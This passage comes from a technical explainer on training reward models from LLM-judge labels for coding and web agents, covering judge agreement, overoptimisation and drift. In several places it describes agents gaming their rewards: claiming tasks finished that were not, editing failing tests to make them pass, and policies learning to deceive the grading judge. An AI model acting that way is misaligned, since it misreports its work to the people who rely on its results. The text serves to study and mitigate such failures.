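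Some low rank correlations reflect the data more than the judge, because when nearly all records deserve about the same score, there is little difference in rank to measure. *Projecting the Emerging Mindset of SWE Agent by Launching a Wild Code Understanding Journey* (2026) had people and judges score 50 records of coding agents. The rank correlation was 0.62 for whether the agent's conclusion was relevant to the task, but −0.09 for whether the record supported the conclusion, even though 98% of the scores on the second question were within one point of each other.

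*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 LLM judges on the narrower question of whether an agent succeeded. Experts labelled 1,302 web-agent trajectories, and where two experts labelled the same trajectories, they agreed on 89.3%. No judge reached 70% precision, so more than 30% of the trajectories each judge marked as successful had failed. These judges were of the GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 generation, and current ones may do much better.

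Many of their mistakes came from believing the agent. A user asked one agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent stopped after putting it in the cart and said so in its closing message, but the judge described the cereal as purchased. Another agent opened the wrong product page and reasoned that it was the right one, and the judge accepted this. A reward model trained on such verdicts can learn to reward an agent's confidence that it has finished.

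### Outcomes

Checking what actually happened avoids relying on anyone's impression, but an automatic check can also be wrong. The web benchmarks in *AgentRewardBench* come with rules that test for success. When these rules pass a trajectory, they are right 83.8% of the time, but they recognise only 55.9% of successes. One rule rejected a correct answer about a national park because the agent had written a full sentence instead of just the name. On WebArena, a benchmark of realistic websites, the three standards gave these success rates:

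| Agent | Experts | GPT-4o judge | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | 18.4% |

The judge rated every agent too highly, and the rules were too strict. Both ranked Qwen above GPT-4o, although the experts placed GPT-4o nine points ahead. A reward model could therefore agree with both a judge and a rule-based check and still be wrong about which agent is better.

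Outcomes from real use are harder to collect. *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides conversations from OpenHands, a platform for coding agents, into 151,837 segments, each running from a user's request to the point where the agent finished. It uses code survival as its main outcome, meaning the share of the lines written in a segment that remain in the final merged change. Only about 4% of segments have this label.

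To learn from the rest, they had o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, mark each segment for 24 rubric features, such as misunderstanding the request, testing too little and, where the user replied, signs of frustration. They then trained a critic with four billion parameters to predict the features for every segment, and survival where it was known. The critic learns to classify single segments rather than compare pairs, so it isn't a Bradley–Terry model. But it gives each attempt a score, so a developer can use it in the same way.

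On new segments from real use, the critic had an AUC of 0.69. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, so it measures pairwise agreement with the outcome. Critics trained only on benchmark results had AUCs of 0.45 to 0.48 on real outcomes, slightly worse than guessing.

Wang, Chen and colleagues tested best-of-8 selection on SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs. Each task had four attempts by agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and four by agents built on Claude Opus 4.5. On the 148 tasks where some attempts succeeded and others failed, the critic chose a successful attempt 73.8% of the time, compared with 57.9% for a random choice and 63.6% for a critic trained without the rubric features. The choice makes no difference on the other 352 tasks, so the critic's gain of 15.9 points over random choice shrinks to about 4.7 points across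 all 500 tasks.

Much of that gain may come from choosing between the two agents. The critic beat a random choice by about 15 points when it picked from four attempts in the combined set, but by only 3.9 points when all four were Sonnet's and 2.6 when all four were Opus's. A developer who uses only one agent would probably see a gain closer to the smaller figures.

The 24 features also show how well a rubric predicts outcomes. On benchmarks, attempts with incomplete work or too little testing, debugging or analysis succeeded 15 to 21 percentage points less often than other attempts. In real use, the effects were weaker and fewer were statistically significant, partly because code survival is a noisy measure, since users may rewrite good code or keep bad code. Even so, a rubric that predicts passing tests may not predict what users keep.

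### Whether the reward model learned the rubric

A reward model can also agree closely with the judge if it has learned a shortcut instead of the rubric. If agents that test their work usually write "all tests pass", the model can match most verdicts by rewarding that phrase.

The simplest check is to measure agreement separately for each criterion, using test pairs that differ only on that criterion. Where such pairs are rare, the developer can instead fit the regression from the study of developers and judges, once to the judge's verdicts and once to the reward model's preferences, and compare the weights. Neither check can rule out a shortcut that always accompanies the criterion in the test data.

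Editing a trajectory separates the two. The developer changes one thing in a record, scores both versions and sees whether the score moves as the rubric requires. For attempt A on the web shop's order history, the edits could be:

| Edit to attempt A | What the score should do |
|---|---|
| Make the test output show a failure, and keep the claim that all tests pass | Fall |
| Restore the faulty rounding, and update the test output to match | Fall |
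| Add an unrequested rewrite of the sorting function | Fall |
| Repeat the closing message in more words | Stay the same |
| Replace "all tests pass" with "the suite ran without failures" | Stay the same |

If the failed test lowers the score by 0.1 and the wordier message raises it by 0.6, the reward model gives more weight to length than to honesty. The developer should also show the judge each edited record next to the original. If the judge penalizes the false claim and the reward model doesn't, more labelled pairs of this kind may help. If neither penalizes it, the problem is in the labels, and the developer has to change the rubric or the judge.

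A judge's accuracy can vary widely from one criterion to another, so it is worth testing each criterion separately. In one set-up in *AgentRewardBench*, GPT-4o mini was right 79% of the time when it reported that an agent was repeating itself, but only 7% when it reported harmful side effects.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) generates pairs of answers that differ mainly in one relevant quality, but warns that such edits can also change irrelevant features. It adds pairs labelled as ties to teach the reward model to ignore those features. *DynaCF* (2026) rejects edited answers that share too few words with the original, with stricter limits for mathematics and code, where a small change can make a correct answer wrong. Edited trajectories also have to stay consistent from step to step. If the developer inserts a failed test but the agent still reports a pass in its next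 message, the edit has added a second fault.

Edits can only test for shortcuts that the developer has thought of. Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, describe a way to search for unknown ones. Their method at OpenAI, called ARGO, looks for a written rubric that makes a judge reproduce a reward model's preferences:

1. A language model writes many candidate rubrics.
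2. A judge applies each rubric to a set of pairs.
3. Each rubric earns a reward for how closely the judge's preference probabilities match the reward model's.
4. Reinforcement learning makes the writer more likely to produce rubrics like the best ones, and the next prompt includes feedback on earlier attempts.

On held-out chat pairs, the best rubrics trained on the reward model's preferences reached about 76% accuracy, while rubrics trained on the users' raw votes reached about 64%. Sodhi and colleagues think the reward model smoothed out noise in the votes, giving the rubric search a cleaner target. If both groups were tested on the reward model's preferences, as in their main results, the rubrics trained on those preferences also had the advantage of training on the same kind of label. The best rubrics still get about a quarter of the preferences wrong, so they describe the reward model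 only partially.

The rubrics nevertheless exposed several problems. One reward model, trained on the votes of ordinary users, favoured concrete results "even if minor inaccuracies" came with them, as well as answers that accepted the user's premise. Another, trained on people's choices between web pages, gave more weight to layout than function and favoured an attractive page with broken buttons.

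These reward models learned from people's preferences, but ARGO could be more informative about one that learned from a judge's, because the developer already has the rubric that the judge was meant to apply. If the search finds a rubric that reproduces the reward model's preferences much better than the original rubric does, the differences between the two may reveal shortcuts in the reward model or biases in the judge.

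### Adding a few human labels

Human labels can correct a bias that no number of judge labels would reveal, but they cost more. In 2023, Lee and colleagues estimated $0.67 for a human label and $0.06 for an AI label covering both display orders, so it makes sense to buy many judge labels and a few human ones.

Pooling human and judge labels may not help much. When Lee and colleagues trained one reward model on both sets of labels for summaries, the resulting language model beat the starting model 71% of the time, compared with 74% when they used human labels alone, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. They already had tens of thousands of human labels, so the judge's labels could add little.

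Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, make better use of a small human sample by modelling the judge's bias. People's preferences follow the usual Bradley–Terry formula, and the judge's have an extra term:

P(the judge prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B) + w(A, B))

Here w is the judge's log-odds on that pair minus people's. It extends the separate term for display order to any bias that depends on measurable features of the pair. Judge labels alone determine only the sum of the score gap and w. Human labels depend only on the gap, so they can be used to separate the two.

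Du and colleagues show that a judge calibrated on a human-labelled sample can still mislead the reward model when the developer also selects which pairs to label. A judge that overrates long records on coding tasks and underrates them by the same amount on web searches appears unbiased in a sample with equal numbers of both. If the developer then buys labels mainly for coding tasks, the errors no longer cancel, and the reward model learns to favour long records.

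Their method, NAOD, therefore chooses pairs that are informative about people's preferences after allowing for uncertainty about the judge's bias. It prioritises errors that would most affect a model trained on the reward. They tested it on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chat answers, with 17 judges, 32 to 512 human labels and 256 to 1,024 judge labels. Policy regret in the table measures how far the behaviour favoured by the fitted reward is from the behaviour favoured by a reference reward fitted to separate human data, so lower is better.

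| Labels used | Accuracy against people | Policy regret (thousandths) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 57.82% | 8.86 |
| Human labels only | 56.84% | 18.25 |
| Human and judge labels, random pairs | 58.22% | 4.88 |
| Human and judge labels, pairs chosen by NAOD | 58.27% | 1.99 |

Adding only the human labels made the starting model worse, presumably because there were so few. Adding judge labels on random pairs as well raised accuracy by 1.4 points and cut regret by about three quarters. Choosing the pairs well instead of randomly more than halved the remaining regret but barely changed accuracy.

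The method needs more human data than the budgets above show, because Du and colleagues learned the form of the judge's bias from 8,575 earlier comparisons with both human and judge labels. They also prove that if the developer learns this form from too little data, NAOD can do worse than a simpler way of choosing pairs. The accuracies are also low in absolute terms, partly because the reward was a linear function of only two features.

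Other methods use human labels to correct the judge after it has answered. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) treats each bias as miscalibration on a group of pairs, such as those with an answer from the judge's own model family, and corrects many groups at once. The corrected probabilities could serve as soft labels for a reward model. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) corrects only the final score, using the judge's error rates for each true label. That would help with the inflated success rates on WebArena, but it can't correct individual training labels.

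Whichever method the developer chooses, they should keep some human labels out of training, because only held-out human labels can show whether the correction worked. About 300 held-out pairs, each from a different task, are enough to reveal a large gap between agreement with the judge and agreement with people, but not to choose between two reward models whose agreement with people differs by a percentage point or two.

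## What agreement predicts once the reward is optimised

Held-out agreement gives every test pair the same weight, but best-of-n and reinforcement learning favour the trajectories that the reward model scores highest. A few badly overrated trajectories can therefore do a lot of harm while barely changing the agreement figure.

### One rare, overrated behaviour

Suppose in one attempt out of 200, a coding agent leaves the bug in place and edits the failing test to make it pass. When such an attempt is paired with another, the judge always prefers the other one. The reward model's training data contained almost no such edits, and the model scores these attempts above all others because their tests pass. On every other kind of pair, it agrees with the judge 85% of the time.

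Only about 1% of random pairs contain an edited test, so overall agreement is still 84.2%. A test set of 200 pairs would include about two of them, too few to notice. But best-of-n picks an edited test whenever the sample contains one:

| Attempts sampled | Chance of picking an edited test |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% |
| 8 | 3.9% |
| 64 | 27% |
| 256 | 72% |
| 1,000 | 99% |

Reinforcement learning can have the same effect faster. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the original agent. With a penalty weight of 1, the ideal trained agent produces each attempt with its original probability times e^score, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. If attempts that edit the tests score 6 points above the others, which all score about the same, the share of attempts that edit the tests rises from 0.5% to 67%.

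Errors in ranking the worse responses can be almost harmless. A reward model that ordered the worse half of all responses at random, but made no other mistakes, would agree with the judge on only 87.5% of pairs, yet it would still pick the best of eight responses more than 99% of the time. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues more generally that performance depends on the reward model's accuracy among the best responses, not on its average error.

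*SWE-RM* provides some evidence of this from real coding agents. Reward models trained on fewer than 5,000 trajectories could make worse choices as the number of attempts grew. A larger sample was more likely to contain an unusual trajectory, and one wrongly high score was enough to decide the choice.

### Gold scores that rise and then fall

Overoptimisation is continued training or selection that raises the reward model's score while the quality of the work falls. Measuring it with people would take a very large number of labels. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) therefore used a reward model with six billion parameters as a gold judge, meaning that its verdicts counted as the truth within the experiment.

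Language models from the GPT-3 series wrote 100,000 pairs of responses to instructions, and the gold judge marked the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. Gao and colleagues held out 10% of the pairs and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then used best-of-n and reinforcement learning to get higher scores from each small model, and scored the resulting responses with the gold judge.

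The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the small model's score kept rising. The gain in gold score, R, followed a simple formula for each method:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the optimised model's outputs have moved from the original's. α describes the early gain, and β describes the later loss. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so their gold scores declined later in optimisation.

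For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 5.9 for 1,000 attempts and 10.0 for 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to 1,000 attempts, and it correctly predicted results up to 60,000. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β). With invented values of 1 for α and 0.2 for β, the peak comes at about 1,400 attempts, far more than most developers would sample. Reinforcement learning moves the policy much further from the original model, so overoptimisation is a more pressing problem there.

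With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Above that, all of them improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. Training for four passes over the same labels instead of one made no difference to the gold score, but using four times as many labels improved it substantially.

Gao and colleagues also found weak evidence that reward models with the same loss on held-out pairs withstand optimisation about equally well, regardless of their size or amount of training data. This is encouraging for held-out tests, but the reward models all belonged to one family and learned from the same kind of data. Held-out loss might be less predictive when comparing reward models with different designs.

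Random error alone can't explain why the gold score falls. Suppose the reward model's score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed with equal variance. Then a response that the reward model scores 2 points above average has an expected gold score 1 point above average. Choosing responses with higher reward model scores would therefore keep raising the expected gold score, though only by half as much. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike any in the training data. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

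The experiment was simpler than training on an LLM judge's verdicts. The gold judge's labels had no noise, and its preferences had no cycles because it gave each response a single score. The experiment also couldn't show what happens when the gold judge is wrong about what people want.

### How much more data helps

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

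√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the developer allows. The reasoning starts from a simple selection problem. If the quality of responses is normally distributed, the best of m responses is about √(2 log m) standard deviations above average. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, so they can't help anyone find a better one than the best of those. A limit on K restricts the gain in a similar way, however many labels there are.

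Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as their gold judge and trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. One language model wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 chat prompts, which gave 300 separate pairs per prompt, and they trained on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. For each reward model, they sampled up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-n reached at any n.

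For the smallest reward model, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak and log M explained 99.0%, which is too close to tell which form is right. Growth proportional to √M or M fitted much worse, explaining 80.3% and 57.1%. For the two larger reward models, √log M fitted significantly better than log M when the labels were free of noise. With noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the gold order, log M fitted the smallest model slightly better.

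Under either formula, returns diminish quickly. Going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 adds no more than going from 3,000 to 30,000, although it takes ten times as many new labels. The fitted curve begins at 600 comparisons and has no threshold at 2,000, perhaps because the newer reward models started from much better language models.

Every training set had 300 comparisons per prompt, so the smallest covered 2 prompts and the largest 1,000. The gain could therefore come from the variety of prompts as much as from the number of labels, and a developer who collected more labels on the same few prompts might gain less.

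The formula also suggests how hard to optimise. K should grow in line with log M, and for best-of-n, K is close to log n − 1. Ten times as many comparisons should therefore support choosing from roughly ten times as many attempts. The formula doesn't give the best K for a particular reward model, and Aouad and colleagues found each peak from the gold scores.

A developer whose labels come from an LLM judge can do much the same, because the judge is still available. For each of 100 tasks, the developer picks the attempt the reward model scores highest out of 4, 16 and 64, and asks the judge to compare each pick with a random attempt at the same task. If the picks win less often at 64 than at 16, selection has gone too far. This takes 300 judge calls, or 600 if the judge sees each pair in both orders, and it tests the highest-scoring trajectories directly. It can't reveal a weakness that the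 judge shares with the reward model.

### Similar agreement, different policies

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared judges' agreement with a gold judge to the results of using those judges in training. The gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model that graded chat responses from 0 to 9. The other judges were Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, fine-tuned on about 164,000 of these grades. Some gave a grade immediately, and others reasoned first. All of them gave absolute scores to single responses, so they aren't Bradley–Terry models, but they have the same role as a reward model trained on a judge's labels.

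Liu and colleagues measured agreement with the gold judge on 738 held-out examples, using Krippendorff's alpha. They then used the fine-tuned judges' grades to train three language models, or policies, for up to 1,200 steps. Finally, they had the gold judge grade the policies' responses to 1,000 new prompts.

| Fine-tuned judge | Alpha | Policies' grades from the gold judge |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 0.88 | Rose, then fell sharply |
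| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 0.90 | Rose, then fell |
| 4B, reasoning | 0.86 | Kept rising to a high level |
| 8B, reasoning | 0.89 | Kept rising to a high level |
| 8B, reasoning, but not trained on the gold judge's reasoning | 0.86 | Rose, then fell |
| 8B, very brief reasoning | 0.80 | Fell more severely than with longer reasoning |

The judge with the highest alpha in the table led to overoptimisation, while a much smaller judge with an alpha of 0.86 did not. Of two judges with an alpha of 0.86, one led to overoptimisation and the other did not. Among the judges that didn't reason, larger ones gave a higher peak and delayed the fall, but none prevented it.

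A smaller experiment used pairwise judges, whose agreement rates are closer to those that developers usually report. The judge without reasoning matched the gold judge on 90.0% of held-out pairs, and the one with reasoning on 94.8%. The policy trained with the judge without reasoning was severely overoptimised despite the 90% agreement.

When Liu and colleagues read the highly graded responses, they found that some policies had learned to deceive the gold judge instead of answering well. Rewriting the gold judge's prompt didn't prevent this, and the same responses won high scores from a different judge on a public benchmark. Training the small judges to reason like the gold judge may have made them share its weaknesses more closely. More generally, a reward model that copied its judge perfectly would also reward any response that deceives the judge.

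### Score variance and other predictors

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that how well training goes also depends on the variance of the reward model's scores across the responses that the policy is likely to produce. Reinforcement learning makes higher-scoring responses more likely, so if the responses all score about the same, there is little difference for it to learn from. Agreement depends only on the order of the scores, so a reward model can agree perfectly with the gold judge even if its scores have almost no variance.

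They prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this minimum time ten times longer. Multiplying all the scores by ten would raise the variance a hundredfold without adding any information, so comparing the variances of different reward models requires putting their scores on a common scale first.

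In their main experiment, Razin and colleagues used an existing reward model as the gold judge and a language model with 2.8 billion parameters as the policy. They trained five Bradley–Terry reward models on different mixtures of pairs written by the policy and pairs written by other models. For comparison, they made a sixth by shrinking the gaps between the gold judge's scores without changing their order.

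| Training pairs written by the policy | Score variance | Agreement on the policy's responses | Agreement on other models' responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Squeezed gold scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

After one pass of reinforcement learning, the gain in gold score correlated with variance at 0.83. It correlated with agreement at −0.28 on the policy's own responses and −0.51 on other models' responses. An average of variance and agreement had the highest correlation with the gain, at 0.94. These correlations come from only six reward models. One of the six is artificial, with perfect agreement and very low variance, and it helps make the correlations with agreement negative.

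High variance isn't enough by itself. In another experiment, a public reward model had the highest variance for every policy tested, and training raised its own score the most. But the gold score didn't rise to match, because the reward model was inaccurate. The best reward model also depended on the policy, because a reward model may separate one policy's responses well and another's hardly at all. In long training, the gold score levels off sooner with an imperfect reward model and may then fall.

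Best-of-n selection uses only the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for it, however small the differences between its scores.

*SWE-RM* provides the closest evidence for coding agents, although its reward models learned from test results, not from a judge. Two early versions were almost equally good at choosing among attempts, raising the share of solved tasks by 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points. In reinforcement learning, one led to steady improvement and the other caused training to collapse.

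With all tasks pooled, the version that worked had an AUC 0.095 higher and a calibration error a third as large. On SWE-bench Live, a set of recent software bugs, an agent trained with a well-calibrated reward model solved 20.4% of tasks, compared with 12.0% for one trained with a poorly calibrated reward model.

A developer can't apply these two measures directly to a Bradley–Terry model trained on same-task pairs, because its scores have an arbitrary offset for each task. The developer can instead compute AUC within each task and calibrate the score gaps. Checking variance is easier, since it requires only the scores of several attempts per task and no labels. In the RLAIF study, the more accurate reward model led to the worse policy, which is another reason to run these checks before a long training run.

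### Drift and what to do about it

As an agent changes during training, its trajectories drift away from those in the reward model's training data. Early in training, an agent that runs the test suite three times may well be more careful than one that runs it once. If the reward model learns to reward test runs, the agent may later run the suite forty times, which none of the labels cover. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) explains that the problem is worst at high scores, because the original model produced few responses good enough to earn them.

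The table from Razin and colleagues shows how a standard held-out test can miss low agreement on the policy's own responses. Of the five reward models, the one trained entirely on other models' responses had the highest agreement on such responses (76.2%) and the lowest on the policy's own (58.7%). Splitting test data by agent model or by time gives some warning, but an agent still in training will keep changing.

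The simplest response to overoptimisation is to limit how far the agent can move from its initial policy. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, and Liu and colleagues found that the penalty didn't prevent overoptimisation. Limiting the agent this way takes almost no extra work, but it also limits the improvement.

To address the cause, the developer collects new pairs from the current agent, has the judge label them, retrains the reward model and continues. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested four rounds of this process with small language models and a larger reward model as gold judge. Each round added preferences on 1,000 instructions. The reward models became more robust, and overoptimisation shrank but didn't disappear. For most versions of the method, the gains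 faded after the third round.

Training each new reward model on all the labels so far worked much better than using only the latest ones or a fixed-size sample. Restarting the policy from its original version in every round was the safest choice, because policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early overoptimisation. But restarting discards the policy's earlier training, and because the labels are pooled, each reward model takes more compute to train than the last.

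Gao and colleagues predicted diminishing returns from additional rounds. If their formula for reinforcement learning holds in every round, splitting the same total movement d into k rounds adds βd log k to the final gold score, so going from one round to two adds as much as going from two to four. Labelling new comparisons for each round is slow and expensive with human labellers. At the price paid for GPT-4's labels in *Codifying the Judge*, 1,000 new comparisons would cost about $18, though long trajectories would cost more.

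**Ensembles** combine the scores of several reward models, so that a mistake by one has less effect. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if the models' errors are independent and average out to zero, the loss from them shrinks like 1/√n for n models. If the models share a bias, the policy learns it no matter how many models there are. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) found real cases of overoptimisation that ensembles didn't prevent.

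This is a serious limitation when every member learns from the same judge. Using several judges helps only partly. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a panel of language models evaluated answers to school mathematics problems. The reward was smoother than with one evaluator, but after long training it still rose while accuracy fell. An ensemble also multiplies the compute needed for scoring. Averaging the members' weights into one model avoids this, and *Rubric Dropout* (2026) gets a similar effect without extra judge calls by scoring with only part of the rubric at a time.

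**Sending uncertain pairs to the judge** uses judge calls where the reward model is most likely to be wrong. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, trained a model that reads two responses together and estimates both the gap between their scores and how far the pair lies from the model's training data. If that distance is above a threshold, a strong judge decides instead, so the threshold determines how often the judge is called.

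They distinguish uncertainty about unfamiliar pairs from uncertainty about pairs whose responses are almost equally good. Asking the judge about an unfamiliar pair may correct a mistake, while asking about a nearly equal pair brings little benefit. The reward model was less accurate on pairs where its uncertainty was higher, and sending those pairs to the judge worked better than sending the same number chosen at random. The method suits drift well because new kinds of trajectory should look unfamiliar to the reward model. It can't help when the training labels overrate a familiar feature.

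Xu and colleagues chose a pairwise model partly because an ordinary reward model's scores have an arbitrary offset for each prompt. Several reward models may therefore give a response different scores and still make the same prediction for every comparison. A developer with an ensemble of ordinary reward models could avoid this problem by measuring how much the models differ on the gap between the scores of two responses to the same prompt.

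Using the judge directly for every reward removes the reward model and its errors, but takes a lot of computation. Liu and colleagues used 32 GPUs to train each policy and another 32 to run the reasoning judge. Comparing responses in pairs took about six times as long as grading them individually.

Training can also exploit the judge's own weaknesses when the judge scores responses directly. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examined rubrics whose criteria mostly reward a response for containing something. Training made responses meet these criteria more often, but the responses also became longer and contained more incorrect claims. The study doesn't establish that the rubrics caused the added length and errors.

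In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), the problem was that the reward was a weighted sum of criteria, so a medical answer could make up for missing a critical point by meeting several easy criteria. After training, answers covered more of the rubric but were less appropriate than the untrained model's, judged by separate criteria from physicians. Grouping the criteria so that related ones had to be met together made the answers more appropriate without reducing coverage.

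When a reward model copies an LLM judge, fresh labels from the judge are usually the best thing to pay for first, because they cover the trajectories the agent now produces and are cheap to collect. Routing unfamiliar trajectories to the judge makes sense if the judge is much more accurate on them than the reward model. If the judge itself is the problem, none of these responses works, and the developer needs human labels or a check that doesn't depend on a judge.

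### Behavioral Self-Rewarding

For coding agents, tests can provide such a check. A common training method samples eight attempts to fix a bug, gives a reward of 1 to those that pass the tests and 0 to the others, and reinforces attempts that score above the group's average. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average, and the agent learns nothing from the task, even if one attempt nearly fixed the bug.

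Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, use a judge to separate such attempts. Their method, Behavioral Self-Rewarding, needs no reward model, because the agent's own language model does the judging:

1. Run the tests and separate the attempts that passed from those that failed.
2. Shorten each trajectory by removing the agent's private reasoning and trimming long outputs.
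3. Show the judge two attempts with the same outcome, in random order, together with the correct patch. It picks the better one and rates the preference as slight, clear or strong.
4. Fit a Bradley–Terry score to each attempt, counting a clear preference twice and a strong one three times.
5. Turn the scores into small bonuses and penalties, and add them to the test results.

Between two failed attempts, the rubric favours the one that made more useful progress, for example by finding the relevant code or running an informative check. The judge compares every pair in groups of two to four attempts. Larger groups usually get fewer comparisons, with attempts paired by similar win-loss records, so eight attempts take 20 comparisons instead of 28.

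In step 4, Wu and colleagues make a separate item-wise fit for each task and outcome and discard it after use. They standardise the scores within each group, set those near the average to zero, and scale the rest so that no bonus or penalty exceeds 0.15. In the main version, only failed attempts receive these adjustments. Since a successful attempt always earns 1, a failed one can never rank above it, whatever the judge's verdicts.

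This scaling discards most of the information about how strong a preference is. If a group contains only two failures, even a slight preference gives one attempt +0.15 and the other −0.15. The effect of these small differences depends on the training algorithm. Wu and colleagues used one that subtracts the average reward of the other attempts. A common alternative also divides by the group's standard deviation. When all the attempts fail, this would make the small differences count as much as the difference between passing and failing.

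They trained Qwen3 agents on 4,578 tasks and tested them on SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 real software bugs, and on SWE-bench-Live Lite, which has 300 more recent ones. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over three evaluation runs.

| Agent and training steps | Verified, tests only | Verified, with self-judging | Live, tests only | Live, with self-judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
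| 14B, 270 steps | 31.0 | 33.2 | 7.1 | 8.7 |
| 14B, 400 steps | 32.1 | 34.7 | 6.3 | 8.1 |
| 32B, 270 steps | 34.4 | 35.5 | 7.7 | 8.6 |

The gains are small but consistent. On Verified, the standard deviations between evaluation runs were 0.5 to 1.7 points, not including the variation from repeating the training. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work at the command line, the improvement was two to four more successes in 267 attempts.

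Two comparisons make it more likely that the judge's verdicts caused the gains. Random bonuses of the same size left the 14B agent at 30.9%, no better than tests alone. Tests-only training also scored lower after 400 steps than self-judging did after 270. That is almost 50% more steps, whereas judging increased training time by only about 20%. Adding bonuses for successful attempts made no further difference, with a score of 33.1%.

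Wu and colleagues also had a stronger model, Kimi K2.5, judge 200 of the same pairs every ten steps. The agent's agreement with Kimi K2.5, measured by F1, was generally between 0.6 and 0.7 and fell somewhat late in training. That is low compared with the other agreement figures for judges, but the agent still improved. The judge saw the agent's current trajectories at every step, so it didn't rely on old training labels that could become outdated, and the tests limited the damage from its mistakes.
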